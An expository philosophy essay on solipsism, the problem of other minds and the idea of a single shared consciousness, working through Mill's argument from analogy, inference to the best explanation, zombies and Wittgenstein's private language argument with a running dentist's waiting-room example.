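# Solipsism, Other Minds and the Idea of a Single Shared Consciousness

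## What solipsism, other minds and one shared consciousness mean

Solipsism is the view that my own mind is the only one. Almost nobody has believed it, but philosophers have found it hard to refute. The problem of other minds is the question of how I know that solipsism is false, or how I can even think of a mind that is not mine. Several religious and philosophical traditions make a claim that sounds quite different, that all conscious beings share one consciousness or are at bottom one self. This raises the question of whether I am alone if everyone is one consciousness and I am that consciousness.

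The physicist Freeman Dyson arrived at the one-self view as a schoolboy. Kolak (2004), in *I Am You*, a book-length defence of the same view, quotes Dyson's recollection: "There is only one of us. We are all the same person." Dyson called the idea Cosmic Unity and thought it solved the problem of injustice "because your sufferings are also mine". A solipsist could not give that reason, since for a solipsist you have no sufferings for me to share. Dyson accepted that everybody's experiences exist but assigned them all to one owner. His view might be a form of solipsism or something close to its opposite, and deciding which requires separating several things that the word "mind" covers.

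### Two people in a waiting room

Ada and Ben are sitting in a dentist's waiting room. Ada has a toothache. Ben has come for a check-up and his teeth feel fine. Both can hear the drill next door.

A subject of experience is whatever has an experience, the "I" to which it appears. Most people would count Ada, who has the ache, and Ben, who does not, as two subjects. The term does not specify what kind of thing a subject is, so it might be a soul, a brain or a whole human being.

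A stream of consciousness is a set of experiences joined by shared awareness and memory, such as the experiences of one waking person. Ada's ache, her hearing of the drill and her memory of a bad night all belong to one stream, while Ben's hearing of the same drill belongs to another. William James popularised the image of the stream in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He observed that each thought in a lecture room "belongs with certain others and with none beside". He found that nothing passes between one person's thoughts and another's: "Absolute insulation, irreducible pluralism, is the law."

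Integration is the joining of experiences so that having one gives access to the others. Ada can notice that the ache seems worse when the drill gets louder, because she experiences both together. Nobody in the room can compare Ada's ache with Ben's comfort in that way, though Ada and Ben can talk about what they feel.

Streams of consciousness need not match bodies one to one. James retells the case of Lucie, a patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet. While Lucie was deep in conversation with someone else, her numb hand wrote answers to questions that Janet whispered. When Janet pressed the writer for a name, it chose Adrienne. It also reported pinches that Lucie did not feel. James took the writer to be a second self in the same body, with its own memories.

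Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, gives the example of two ashtrays of the same design at either end of a coffee table. Even if they match in every detail, there are still two of them. Suppose Ben develops a toothache indistinguishable from Ada's. People might say that the two have "the same pain", but most would count two pains, as they count two ashtrays. The claim that everyone is one self is about numerical identity, so it would not follow from people being much alike deep down or feeling for one another.

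These terms let us count streams and subjects separately, and much of the dispute over one consciousness is about the number of subjects. Closed individualism is the common view that each person is a distinct subject who lasts through a life, so there are two subjects in the waiting room. Empty individualism is the view that no subject lasts from one moment to another. If so, the subject who sat down in Ada's chair is not the one who now hears the receptionist call her name. Open individualism is the view that one and the same subject has every experience, including both Ada's ache and Ben's comfort. All three views accept that Ada's tooth hurts. Arnold Zuboff calls his version of open individualism universalism. According to Closer To Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism*, he thinks people seem separate because their experiences are not integrated.

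### Kinds of solipsism

The logician Charles McCarty argues in *Solipsism for everyone* (2020) that there are several kinds of solipsism. His list includes moral solipsism, the view that I alone matter morally, and a kind that comes on while driving in heavy traffic, which he thinks may be peculiarly American. Four other kinds are relevant to the puzzle about a single shared consciousness.

Solipsism about experiences is the view that no experiences exist outside my own stream. If Ben held this view, he would believe that there is no ache across the room, only the appearance of a woman holding her jaw.

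Solipsism about subjects is the view that I am the only subject of experience. It ordinarily needs no separate name, because if each stream of experience has its own subject, anyone who denies that there are other streams will also deny that there are other subjects. Without that assumption, a person can accept that there are other streams but deny that there are other subjects. Ben could accept that the ache is real and that somebody feels it, and still maintain that whoever feels it is numerically the same subject as himself.

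Epistemological solipsism is the view that I can know of no mind but my own, and conceptual solipsism is the view that I cannot even think of an experience that is not mine. Anita Avramides distinguishes them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*. An epistemological solipsist can allow that Ada may be in agony, but holds that Ben has no way of knowing it. A conceptual solipsist holds that Ben cannot even wonder about it. Ludwig Wittgenstein saw a real difficulty behind this second view, extravagant as it sounds. If Ben has to imagine Ada's pain on the model of his own, he has to imagine a pain that he does not feel on the model of one that he does. He can easily imagine an ache moving from his tooth to his elbow, but he is still imagining his own pain rather than Ada's.

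All four views must be stated with the word "I" rather than a name. Bertrand Russell once described solipsism as the claim that he, Bertrand Russell, alone exists. McCarty objects that solipsism would then be false forever once Russell died, no matter who asserted it. The difference between a name and "I" also matters when we talk about pain. Anyone can state the fact that Ada is in pain, but when Ada says "I am in pain", she seems to state a first-person fact, one that holds only from one subject's point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any such fact beyond the fact that Ada is in pain.

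In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, Stephen Thornton argues that "I am the only mind that exists" does not adequately define solipsism. The sole survivor of a nuclear war could correctly believe that hers is the only mind left, but she would not be a solipsist, because she knows what it was for other people to think and suffer. McCarty makes the same objection with Russell as the sole survivor of a cosmic apocalypse.

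The easiest repair is to let "exists" cover all of time. This handles the survivor, who believes that many other minds once existed, but it does not go far enough. McCarty also mentions God before the creation, whom nobody regards as having been a solipsist, and we can go further and imagine a god who never created anything. That god would be right to think that no other mind ever exists, and could still fully understand the minds it had chosen not to create.

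Thornton's entry therefore defines solipsism as a claim about meaning. The true solipsist understands "pain" to mean "my pain" and so, unlike the survivor, can make no sense of the idea that someone else is in pain. McCarty repairs the definition differently. He argues that a solitary mind that thought only of pickle relish would not make solipsism true either, and he adds a requirement of completeness. The solipsist must hold that neither reason nor the senses could show anything to be missing from her world of appearances.

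Both proposals deal with the survivor, but Thornton's definition is narrower than ordinary usage. Suppose that Ben understands what it would be for Ada to have a toothache but believes, with no catastrophe to point to, that nobody but him has ever felt anything. Most people would call him a solipsist, but Thornton's definition excludes him. It seems better to treat the plain denial of other experiences and the claim about meaning as two separate views. The survivor's belief is neither, because it rests on what happened to everybody else.

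### Descartes' doubt and other people

The modern problem of other minds goes back to René Descartes, who in his *Meditations* of 1641 set out to doubt whatever he could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how his doubt grows in stages: the senses sometimes deceive, a long stretch of experience might be a dream, and an evil demon might be deceiving him into thinking that there is a world beyond appearances at all. Descartes can still be sure that he exists and that things appear to him as they do, but this self is a solitary consciousness with no guaranteed tie to any body. Thornton complains that Descartes gets back to a world with other people in it only by appealing to the goodness of God, who would not have made him to believe in such a world if there were none. Few philosophers would now rely on that appeal.

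Descartes wrote little about other minds. His most quoted passage on the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Other Minds*, comes from the Second Meditation. He looks out of the window and would normally say he sees men crossing the street, but he asks whether he sees more than hats and coats "which could conceal automatic machines".

This is easily confused with a more familiar doubt, which Avramides calls "thin". Ada may be playing down her toothache because she is brave, or exaggerating it in the hope that the dentist will see her first. Ben can be wrong about what she feels, but he can often find out by asking her or watching her for longer. The demon raises what Avramides calls "thick" doubt: perhaps everyone except me is an automaton or a zombie, an imagined being that behaves, and may be built, like a conscious person but has no experience. Watching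 for longer does not help here, because a zombie would wince whenever a conscious person would.

The everyday doubt about whether Ada is in pain does not gradually become the radical doubt about whether she has a mind. In *Scepticism about Other Minds*, Gomes uses pretence to explain why. To fake a toothache, Ada must want to mislead Ben and believe that holding her jaw will do it. So she has a mind whether she is in pain or pretending. To doubt that she has a mind at all, a sceptic has to suppose that she might be a robot or a zombie.

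The history fits this division fairly well. Greek sceptics asked how one person can know what another feels, but it is doubtful that they ever asked whether others feel anything. Even after Descartes, John Locke asked whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, which assumes that the other man has a mind. The question of whether other minds exist came up earlier in India than in Europe. The Indian Buddhist Dharmakīrti wrote a proof in the seventh century that other streams of consciousness exist, a thousand years before Descartes's *Meditations*.

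The problem of other minds may have a more interesting source than demons and zombies. Gomes notes that the same kind of doubt applies to almost anything, since the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with false memories. He finds other minds distinctive because they raise a conflict between three claims, each tempting on its own: if I know something, there is some means by which I know it; there is no means of knowing truths about another's mind; and I do know such truths. Ben knows by introspection whether his own teeth ache, but he cannot introspect Ada's ache. He sees her hand on her jaw, but many philosophers would say that he does not perceive the ache. He might infer the ache from the hand, but then the inference needs a defence. Most replies to the sceptic dispute the second claim by trying to show that either perception or inference is good enough for knowledge.

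Asking how Ben can know about the ache also assumes that he can think about it. In *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, Gomes treats the possibility of such thought as the more basic issue, because someone who cannot conceive of another person's pain can neither know nor doubt that it exists.

No great philosopher has been a solipsist. Thornton argues that solipsism has still had so much attention because it follows from assumptions that a great many philosophers, and other people, accept without question: that I know the contents of my own mind best, that there is no necessary link between what a body does and what, if anything, it feels, and that my experiences are private to me. Whether solipsism does follow from these is open to dispute. John Stuart Mill thought he could start from his own case and infer by analogy that other people have minds.

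### What "one consciousness" can mean

"One shared consciousness" can refer to at least four claims. The first is that reality consists of one kind of stuff, which is mental. The second, the cosmic mind view, is that one universal consciousness is basic and that individual minds are parts, aspects or appearances of it. The third, open individualism, is that one subject has every experience. The fourth, found in some Indian traditions, is that a single witnessing self is aware in every creature and is distinct from the passing thoughts and feelings it observes.

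The claim about what things are made of doesn't settle how many minds there are. If all the chairs in a waiting room are made of beech, it doesn't follow that there is only one chair. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist, denied that matter exists outside minds, but he believed in God and in many finite spirits. He needed a separate reason to believe in the finite spirits, and he argued that the movements and speech he observed pointed to other minds as their source. If that reasoning failed, he would have no defence against solipsism, but his idealism would still not have told him how many minds there are. Loose wording can obscure this, as in a definition of solipsism that McCarty found on the internet, which begins "The mind is the sole existent". If "the mind" refers to a kind of thing, as "the whale" does in "the whale is a mammal", the sentence can be true in a world with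 billions of minds.

The other three claims are about how many there are of something, though not of the same thing. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger sharply distinguished two of them. In a passage that Kolak quotes, he wrote that knowledge, feeling and choice are "numerically one in all men, nay in all sensitive beings", but denied that he meant each person is a piece of an infinite being. He reasoned that if I were a piece, I could still ask which piece I am and what distinguishes it from the rest. That question would not arise if there were only one subject. A cosmic mind with parts might therefore contain as many subjects as common sense supposes.

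McCarty remarks that if one person's solipsism were true, everyone else's would be false. Suppose Ada and Ben each say, "I am the only subject of experience." On the common view, both are wrong. If Ben is an ordinary solipsist and is right, Ada has no mind. If open individualism is correct, both statements are true, even when Ada has a toothache and nothing in Ben's stream of experience gives him access to it.

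## Reasoning from one's own case: the argument from analogy

Ben cannot feel Ada's toothache, but he has had toothaches of his own. He remembers a decayed tooth, then the pain, then groaning and holding his jaw. When he sees Ada with a bad tooth and a hand on her jaw, he can reason that pain probably comes between the two for her as well. Philosophers call this the argument from analogy. According to Alec Hyslop's older entry on other minds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was the dominant answer to the problem until about the middle of the twentieth century, and it is still the answer ordinary people are most likely to give.

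### Mill's argument

The best-known version comes from Mill, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). Mill held that a mind may be nothing more than a series of feelings, together with the possibility of having more. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had objected that on such a theory I am alone in the universe. Mill replied that the theory allows other series of feelings, as real as my own, and he then asked what evidence I have for them. His answer can be set out in six steps:

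1. In my own case, a change in my body comes first, then a feeling, then outward behaviour.
2. In my own case, the bodily change produces the behaviour by way of the feeling, and could not produce it without the feeling.
3. Other people have bodies like mine, and in them the same kinds of bodily change regularly precede the same kinds of behaviour.
4. So something in other people must connect the two. Either it is feeling, as in me, or it is something else and they are automatons.
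5. What experience shows to be a mark of feeling in my own case is a mark of feeling elsewhere too.
6. So other people probably have feelings.

Mill thought the fifth step was ordinary scientific practice. When Newton argued that the force that brings down the apple also holds the planets in their orbits, he only had to show that no other force was needed to explain the orbits, not that no other force could move the planets.

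The second step is less secure than Mill made it sound. Ben has felt pain between the decay and the groan, but the decay might have made him groan even if he had felt no pain. People pull their hands off a hot stove before it starts to hurt, so behaviour that looks like a response to pain sometimes comes before the pain.

The argument from analogy does not require a belief in matter. Mill analysed physical objects as permanent possibilities of sensation, so believing in Calcutta means believing that one would have certain sensations if one were on the banks of the Hooghly. On this view, human bodies are also groups of possible sensations, but a person can still observe that one group is connected with all their own feelings and that many other groups closely resemble it. Mill wrote in a footnote that he thought other minds were the only external things whose reality anyone could prove.

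The argument supports the existence of other series of feelings. Mill thought a self might be no more than such a series, so he could count one self for each. But the six steps alone do not settle whether Ada's series and Ben's have two subjects or one. The argument therefore counts against solipsism about experiences, and an open individualist can use it unchanged.

### Russell and Ayer

In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) turned Mill's fifth step into a general rule, which he called the postulate of analogy. Suppose that whenever we can observe both A and B, we have reason to believe that A causes B. If we then observe one and cannot tell whether the other occurred, the other is probable. Ben uses this rule when he observes a groan (B) and infers an ache (A).

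Russell thought that analogy was only part of our reason for believing in other minds. He also pointed out that we accept what people tell us only because we think there is a mind behind the words. This makes it harder for Ben to settle the matter by asking Ada, because her answer is evidence about her toothache only if he already takes her to be more than an automaton.

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer maintained that no argument can make a completely unverifiable hypothesis probable. He therefore treated statements about other people's minds as statements about their behaviour, but statements about his own mind as reports of private sensations. Alex Byrne, in notes for a 2003 MIT seminar, points out that on this view, when Ada says "I am in pain", she and Ben attach different meanings to the sentence. Ayer later recognised that his early position was incoherent, and by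 1956 he was defending a version of the argument from analogy.

### A conclusion that nobody can check

Ayer's early worry became one of the two standard objections. The philosopher John Wisdom compared the argument with seeing lights behind the blinds across the street, hearing the clatter of cups and concluding that the neighbours are having tea. Anyone who doubts this can cross the street and look, but Ben cannot observe Ada's ache. He can test predictions, such as that she will flinch at iced water, but a zombie would flinch too. Even telepathy would not help, and Ayer remarked that in this respect it is "no better than the telephone". If Ben felt a pain whenever Ada's tooth throbbed, he would know that he was in pain but would still have to infer that she was.

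Gilbert Ryle thought the argument decisively fails because checking its conclusion is logically impossible, not just beyond our powers. Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied in a 1972 paper, *The Analogical Inference to Other Minds*, that it is not obvious why this should matter. Scientists accept many hypotheses that nobody will ever check directly, and the evidence for a hypothesis does not seem weaker if checking it is impossible in principle rather than only in practice.

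Some critics accept that an indirect argument can be good, but only where a direct check is possible. Hyslop gives two replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The first, from Carl Wellman, is that the possibility of getting more evidence cannot change how good the present evidence is. The second, from Hyslop's paper with Jackson, is that if Ben could check, he might find that he was right or that he was wrong. If the possibility of confirmation counted in the argument's favour, the possibility of refutation would count against it, and the two would cancel out.

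These replies seem right but incomplete. An uncheckable conclusion can have good evidence behind it, but checking usually also gives us a record of how often a kind of inference succeeds. Wisdom noted that the argument about tea would not persuade someone who had never left their own house. The rest of us trust it because we have been in many houses where cups were clattering and people were drinking tea. Ben has no such record for minds, because he has only ever been inside his own.

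### Generalising from one case

The other standard objection is that one case is far too few. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds* (2009), quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who thinks an induction from one case to billions hardly deserves to be called an argument. Someone who came across a radio would be wrong to conclude that all hard rectangular objects emit complex noises. A single case is no guide unless we have reason to think it typical, and the sceptic questions whether I am typical.

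Ayer answered that he had observed many cases. Ben, too, has had hundreds of aches, itches and frights, each with its own behaviour. They all happened to Ben, but sound inductions often start from cases that have something in common.

Hyslop and Jackson showed why this does not work. Some of what Ben's body does, such as turning over in dreamless sleep, comes with no mental state. So he can conclude at most that a good deal of human behaviour comes with mental states. That could be true even if Ada had never felt anything, as long as enough other people had. Ben needs to know that each body like his has feelings, but his hundreds of aches all come from one body. Similarly, someone who listened to the same radio every day for years would not learn from it whether other rectangular objects make sounds.

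Benham accepts that the argument rests on a single case but denies that this defeats it. Even a sample of one can be typical. A chemist can learn about gold in general from an experiment on a single lump, because lumps of gold hardly vary. According to Benham, the strength of an analogy depends much more on how similar the things compared are in relevant respects than on how many of them there are.

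This shows that one case can be enough, though the example of gold relies on a lot of background knowledge. Chemists know from testing many samples of many elements that samples of the same element behave alike, but nobody has tested a range of human bodies for consciousness. Benham also concedes that it is hard to say which similarities are relevant. A person and the table they are sitting at are both three-dimensional and the same distance from San Diego, but nobody concludes from this that the table has feelings.

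Elliott Sober gives an everyday example in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000). It seems sensible to infer from my own navel that other people have navels, but silly to infer from my bow tie that everybody owns one. Ben needs a reason to think that everyone has feelings, as with navels, and not just some people, as with bow ties.

### Like causes and like effects

Hyslop looks for that reason in causation. Sometimes it takes many cases to establish that one thing causes another, but sometimes one is enough. Hyslop and Jackson argued in 1972 that Ben can establish the necessary causal link from his own experience. Like Mill, they had in mind the link between feelings and behaviour. Ben's pain makes him groan, and since Ada is groaning, she is probably in pain.

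Inferring like causes from like effects is risky because different causes can produce the same effect. People cry from grief, for example, but also from cutting onions. Ada's groan might have a purely physical cause that involves no feeling. The second half of Russell's postulate is open to the same objection.

In his 1995 book *Other Minds*, Hyslop therefore relied on a different link. Physical states of Ben's body, in particular of his brain, cause his aches. Similar causes have similar effects, so if Ada's brain is in a similar state, she has a similar ache. Her groaning is then useful mainly as a clue to the state of her brain. Mill had cited both bodies, as the condition of feelings, and behaviour, as their result, while Hyslop's version relies mainly on bodies.

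This is an improvement, but like causes guarantee like effects only if they are complete causes. Two similar matches, struck in the same way, may behave differently if one is damp. Ben can learn a good deal about what his pains depend on, for example by noticing that an injection in the gum stops them, but he cannot vary the fact that the body is his own. A sceptic can suggest that the complete cause of Ben's ache is a certain brain state plus something that only Ben has, and none of Ben's observations rules this out. He has to assume that what holds for one body holds for any other just like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hyslop considers this principle, the uniformity of nature, central to the argument.

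Stephen Thornton, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that followers of Descartes are entitled to use the argument from analogy. If no logical connection links minds to bodies, he argues, similarities between bodies are irrelevant, and we have as much reason to think a table is in pain as to think Ada is. But there is no logical connection between smoke and fire either, and smoke is good evidence of fire because fire causes it. Thornton's argument is a stronger objection to the assumption that Ben understands what it would be for somebody else to be in pain. Norman Malcolm challenges the same assumption when he attacks the phrase "I know from my own case".

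A sceptic could reject the uniformity of nature altogether, but then no inductive argument would work, about minds or anything else. *Other Voices, Other Minds* points out that solipsism is a more definite view, one that allows that a few things are known, so a reply to it may take induction and memory for granted. A solipsist who expects breakfast tomorrow already relies on nature being uniform. The remaining dispute is whether that uniformity extends to consciousness.

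### How much the uniformity premise contributes

Suppose Ben has no idea what proportion of human bodies are conscious, so he regards every proportion from none to all as equally likely. He can then use the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after s positive results in n trials, the probability that the next result will be positive is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before Ben takes his own case into account, the rule gives Ada a 1/2 chance of being conscious. When he counts himself as one trial with a positive result, her chance rises to 2/3.

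Suppose instead that Ben is 90% confident that bodies like his are either all conscious or all unconscious, with even odds between the two. For the remaining 10% he keeps Laplace's assumption. Because Ben is conscious, such bodies can't all be unconscious. So if the all-or-none assumption is correct, Ada is certainly conscious, and if it is not, her chance of being conscious is 2/3 as before. Her overall chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 97%.

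The difference grows as Ben considers more people. Under Laplace's assumption, the chance that the next m people are all conscious is only 2/(m + 2).

| Ben's confidence that like bodies are all conscious or all not | Chance that Ada is conscious | Chance that Ada and nine other patients all are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 17% |
| 50% | 83% | 58% |
| 90% | 97% | 92% |

The chance that all eight billion people are conscious falls to about one in four billion in the top row but is still 90% in the bottom row. Ben's starting odds within the all-or-none assumption matter less. If he had thought "all unconscious" nine times as likely as "all conscious", he would still end up 88% confident that Ada is conscious.

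Ben's own case does nothing to justify the 90%. Both assumptions gave him an even chance of being conscious, so finding that he is conscious favours neither. His confidence in uniformity must have some other basis.

Sober suggests that we may extrapolate from ourselves to others when common causes have acted on both. Ben can expect Ada to have a navel because they share ancestors and developed from similar genes in similar ways. They have no comparable common cause for wearing bow ties. Consciousness seems more like the navel, because it depends so closely on the state of the body. Ben loses it under a general anaesthetic and could lose it from a blow to the head. It is therefore reasonable to treat consciousness as a biological trait, and it would be extraordinary for such a basic trait to occur in only one member of a species.

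A solipsist can reply that we learned how biological traits are distributed by examining many bodies, and that consciousness is the one trait we cannot examine this way. That is true, and it is why the argument falls short of proof. But the solipsist's only reason for treating consciousness as an exception to a very general pattern is that nobody can check whether it is one.

### Could I have found myself unconscious?

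The calculation treated Ben's consciousness as the result of a trial that might have gone the other way. But Ben could never have looked and found that he was unconscious. If researchers phone people to ask whether they own a telephone, everyone who answers will say yes, so the researchers can't learn how many people don't own one. Ben's observation of his own consciousness may have the same defect.

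Byrne sets out the test of evidence that Sober's discussion relies on. An observation supports a hypothesis only if the observation is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The statistician I. J. Good gives an example of a positive instance that fails this test. Suppose you know that you live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 ravens, all black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. You pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This was about ten times more likely in the second world, so the black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black.

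Whether Ben's consciousness passes the test depends on exactly what he learns. Suppose there are twenty people in the building, and it is equally likely that all twenty are conscious or that exactly one is. If Ben learns that Ben in particular is conscious, the probability that all twenty are conscious rises to about 95%, because his being conscious was certain if all twenty were and had a one in twenty chance if only one was. If he learns only that whoever is asking the question is conscious, the odds stay even, because that was certain either way.

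Ben could not have observed the opposite, but that alone does not decide between these descriptions. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has excellent reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. However, the prisoner existed before the shots and might have died, whereas it is less clear that there was ever anyone who might have turned out to be an unconscious Ben. If "I" refers to a human being, Ben might have been a zombie, and it is informative that he is not. But if "I" refers to a subject of experience, it could never have been unconscious from the start.

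The argument survives even the less favourable description, though it becomes weaker. Suppose Ben learns only that somebody is conscious. With billions of bodies, this was practically certain under Laplace's assumption but had only an even chance under the all-or-none assumption, so Ben's confidence in the latter falls from 90% to about 82%. If the all-or-none assumption is true, one conscious body, however Ben learned of it, means that all like bodies are conscious, including Ada's. If Laplace's assumption is true instead, which now has a probability of about 18%, he has learned nothing about Ada in particular, and her chance of being conscious is one half. Overall, the probability that she is conscious is still about 91%.

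### Animals and people unlike oneself

The more a creature differs from Ben, the less he can infer about it from his own case. Benham regards this as a merit of the argument, because it explains why many people are more cautious about attributing consciousness to animals and robots than to other humans. The caution is justified only if the differences matter to feeling, and Ben cannot tell from his own case which ones do.

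Something may also resemble Ben in only its body or only its behaviour. A patient who is awake but paralysed has a brain like Ben's but shows hardly any behaviour, while a robot might groan when damaged but have no brain. Hyslop's version of the argument gives Ben good reason to believe that the patient has feelings, but no reason to believe that the robot does.

For animals, Sober adds a condition. As Byrne explains it, similar behaviour in two species supports similar mental states only if both inherited it from a common ancestor. It is then simpler to suppose that they also inherited the same inner cause than that two different causes evolved. If dogs and humans cry out when hurt because their common ancestor did, a dog's yelp is some evidence of pain. That evidence may disappear if their nervous systems turn out to differ in a relevant way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,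 supporters of inference to the best explanation claim to do better here because they do not require other creatures to resemble us.

Humans also differ from one another, so the argument is a safer guide to whether someone has a mind than to what is in it. A few people are born unable to feel pain. If Ben met one of them with a badly decayed tooth, he might wrongly infer that it ached. That person could use Mill's argument to conclude that Ben sees colours and hears the drill, but could not use it to infer his pain, because they have never felt any.

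## Answers that do not start from one's own case

In the argument from analogy, Ben generalises from the only mind he has ever observed. Many philosophers have looked for an answer that doesn't rely on his own pain. Some treat Ada's pain as a hypothesis, much as physicists treat the electron. Others argue that anyone who understands the word "pain" can already apply it to other people, and still others that Ben can simply see that Ada is in pain.

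### Pain as a hypothesis

In 1984 the philosopher Robert Pargetter proposed that we know about other minds by inference to the best explanation, as physicists know about electrons. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what happens in their instruments better than anything else does. Such an inference can lead us to things of a kind that nobody has observed, whereas ordinary induction takes us from observed cases to more of the same, as when someone who has seen many black ravens expects the next one to be black.

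Stemmer (1987), in *The Hypothesis of Other Minds*, retells Pargetter's example of a man with a deep cut in his hand. The man looks pale and tense, clutches the hand, groans and says that it hurts. Pargetter thought the best explanation was that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much like ours when we cut ourselves.

Anita Avramides's entry on other minds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the rival explanations that Pargetter rejected. God might be working other people like puppets, I might be the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, or other people might have mental states of an entirely different nature from mine. The puppet hypothesis is a poor explanation because it would fit anything the man did. If only my behaviour has mental causes, groaning needs one explanation in my case and another in everybody else's. The third explanation is harder to dismiss,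 because the man would behave in exactly the same way if his states were quite unlike mine but had the same causes and effects as pain.

Pargetter's method seems to avoid generalising from one case, because its evidence is the man's behaviour rather than my own experience. It could also support belief in the mind of an octopus, which hardly resembles me. But its conclusion is no easier to check than the conclusion of the argument from analogy.

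### Why zombies are a problem for this inference

Stemmer objected that Pargetter had overlooked a better explanation. The best explanation has to cover all the evidence, including evidence about the nervous system. For example, cutting certain nerves makes injured people groan less, and brain damage can change what people seem to believe. So Pargetter's explanation needs neural states as well as pain. Stemmer proposed keeping the neural states and dropping pain from the explanation. The man's injury produces a neural state, which makes him clutch his hand and say "I am in pain". This account predicts everything that Pargetter's does with fewer unobserved states, so it is better by the usual scientific standards.

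Stemmer applied this to everyone, including himself. He held that when he was in pain he was merely in a certain neural state. If pain is that neural state, his hypothesis gives no reason to doubt other minds, because Ada can be in the same state. But if pain is something more, Stemmer has described a zombie, a being that has the neural state but feels no pain.

A zombie with Ada's brain would wince whenever Ada would, and for the same physical reasons, so her wince is no evidence that she is conscious rather than a zombie. If Ben at first thinks the two equally likely, he should still think so after watching her wince a thousand times. To favour one hypothesis, he needs a reason other than her behaviour, such as simplicity, and on Stemmer's argument, simplicity seems to favour the zombie hypothesis.

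David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), thinks zombies probably could not exist in our world, because laws of nature connect brains like ours with experience. But he finds no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, any more than in the idea of a mile-high unicycle, and he argues that anyone who claims there is a contradiction should say where it lies.

Functionalists answer the problem by defining pain as whatever inner state injuries typically cause and that typically causes wincing, so anything in that state is in pain. Alec Hyslop, in his older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that this does not make other minds any easier to establish. Functionalism is a theory about all minds, but a functionalist can test it directly only against their own. They would need to know that Ada has a mind before they could know that the theory holds for it.

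### How one's own case returns

Andrew Melnyk argued in 1994 that Pargetter had not explained how ordinary people reasonably come to believe in other minds. Most of them know little about brains and have to rely on groans, gestures and words. This evidence might lead them to suppose that something inside a person causes the groaning, but it does not show that the cause hurts. Someone who has had toothache can add that part from their own experience. The inference to electrons was different, because physicists did not need to know what it was like to be an electron. Melnyk did not reject inference to the best explanation, but he thought it had to be combined with evidence from one's own case, and perhaps with other approaches.

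Chalmers argues that even complete physical knowledge would not show that anyone is conscious. An observer who knew everything about the particles and forces in the universe, but had never had an experience, would discover organisms that talk about mysterious inner feelings. The most natural conclusion might be that the organisms talk about such feelings without having them.

Chalmers nevertheless doubts that anyone will find a better answer to the problem of other minds than inference to the best explanation. His version starts from his own case. He notices that whenever he is conscious of something, information about it is directly available to guide what he does and says. He calls this availability "awareness". The simplest law that would explain the pattern is that awareness always comes with consciousness. Other laws would fit his experience equally well, such as that awareness produces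 consciousness only in Australians, only within a hundred million miles of a star, or only in David Chalmers. He rejects these as arbitrary, comparing them to a version of Newton's third law that exempts objects made of gold.

Ben can reason in the same way. If experience is something over and above the physical facts, he has at least three hypotheses to compare:

| Hypothesis | What it requires | Fits Ada's behaviour? | Fits Ben's own toothaches? |
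|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is conscious | Physical laws | Yes | No |
| Everyone with a brain like Ben's is conscious | Physical laws and a law linking such brains to experience | Yes | Yes |
| Only Ben is conscious | The same laws, with an exception for everyone else | Yes | Yes |

Ben's own toothaches rule out what would otherwise be the simplest hypothesis, that nobody is conscious. A law without an exception is still simpler than the same law with one. Simplicity therefore also gives Ben a reason for the confidence in uniformity that the argument from analogy needed, though it is hard to say how much confidence it justifies. Chalmers admits that he is assuming that the world is simple and reasonable, and that without this assumption "anything goes". But the appeal to simplicity is a better reply to the solipsist than Pargetter's, because it explains why Ben should not treat himself as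 an exception.

### The private language argument

Norman Malcolm thought that this reasoning goes wrong as soon as Ben claims to know from his own case what pain is. John Locke had claimed that we get our ideas of mental states only by reflecting on our own minds. Malcolm drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that no word could get its meaning from such reflection alone.

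Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary about a sensation and writes "S" whenever it occurs. The diarist cannot define "S" in ordinary words, and nobody else could ever find out what it stands for. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The diarist tries to give "S" a meaning by concentrating on the sensation and resolving to call it "S".
2. A word has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to.
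3. When the diarist writes "S" again, they can compare the new sensation only with their memory of the old one, and they have no independent way to check that memory.
4. So, as Wittgenstein put it, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right".
5. So there is no difference between correct and incorrect uses of "S", and it has no meaning.

If "pain" worked like "S", it would be meaningless too. But people use "pain" successfully, so it must get its meaning another way. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Thornton explains Wittgenstein's view that "I am in pain" is usually a learned substitute for groaning. Children learn it along with other people's words for pain, in situations that everyone can observe.

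Many philosophers reject the fourth step. A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that all checking has to end with somebody recognising something. If Ben forgets what a word means, he can look it up in a dictionary, but then he has to recognise the letters on the page. Why should he be able to recognise a letter but not a sensation? One answer is that Ben can look again or ask somebody else, whereas the diarist has only memory. That difference is real, but it shows only that nobody could detect the diarist's mistakes, not that the diarist couldn't make any.

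Even if the private language argument succeeds, it does not prove that other minds exist. Hyslop points out that the argument requires only that somebody else could in principle check how a word is used, so Robinson Crusoe can still have a language on his island. Thornton goes further, arguing that solipsists need a language to state or even think their view, and that language exists only in a social setting. He concludes that solipsism presupposes the other minds it denies.

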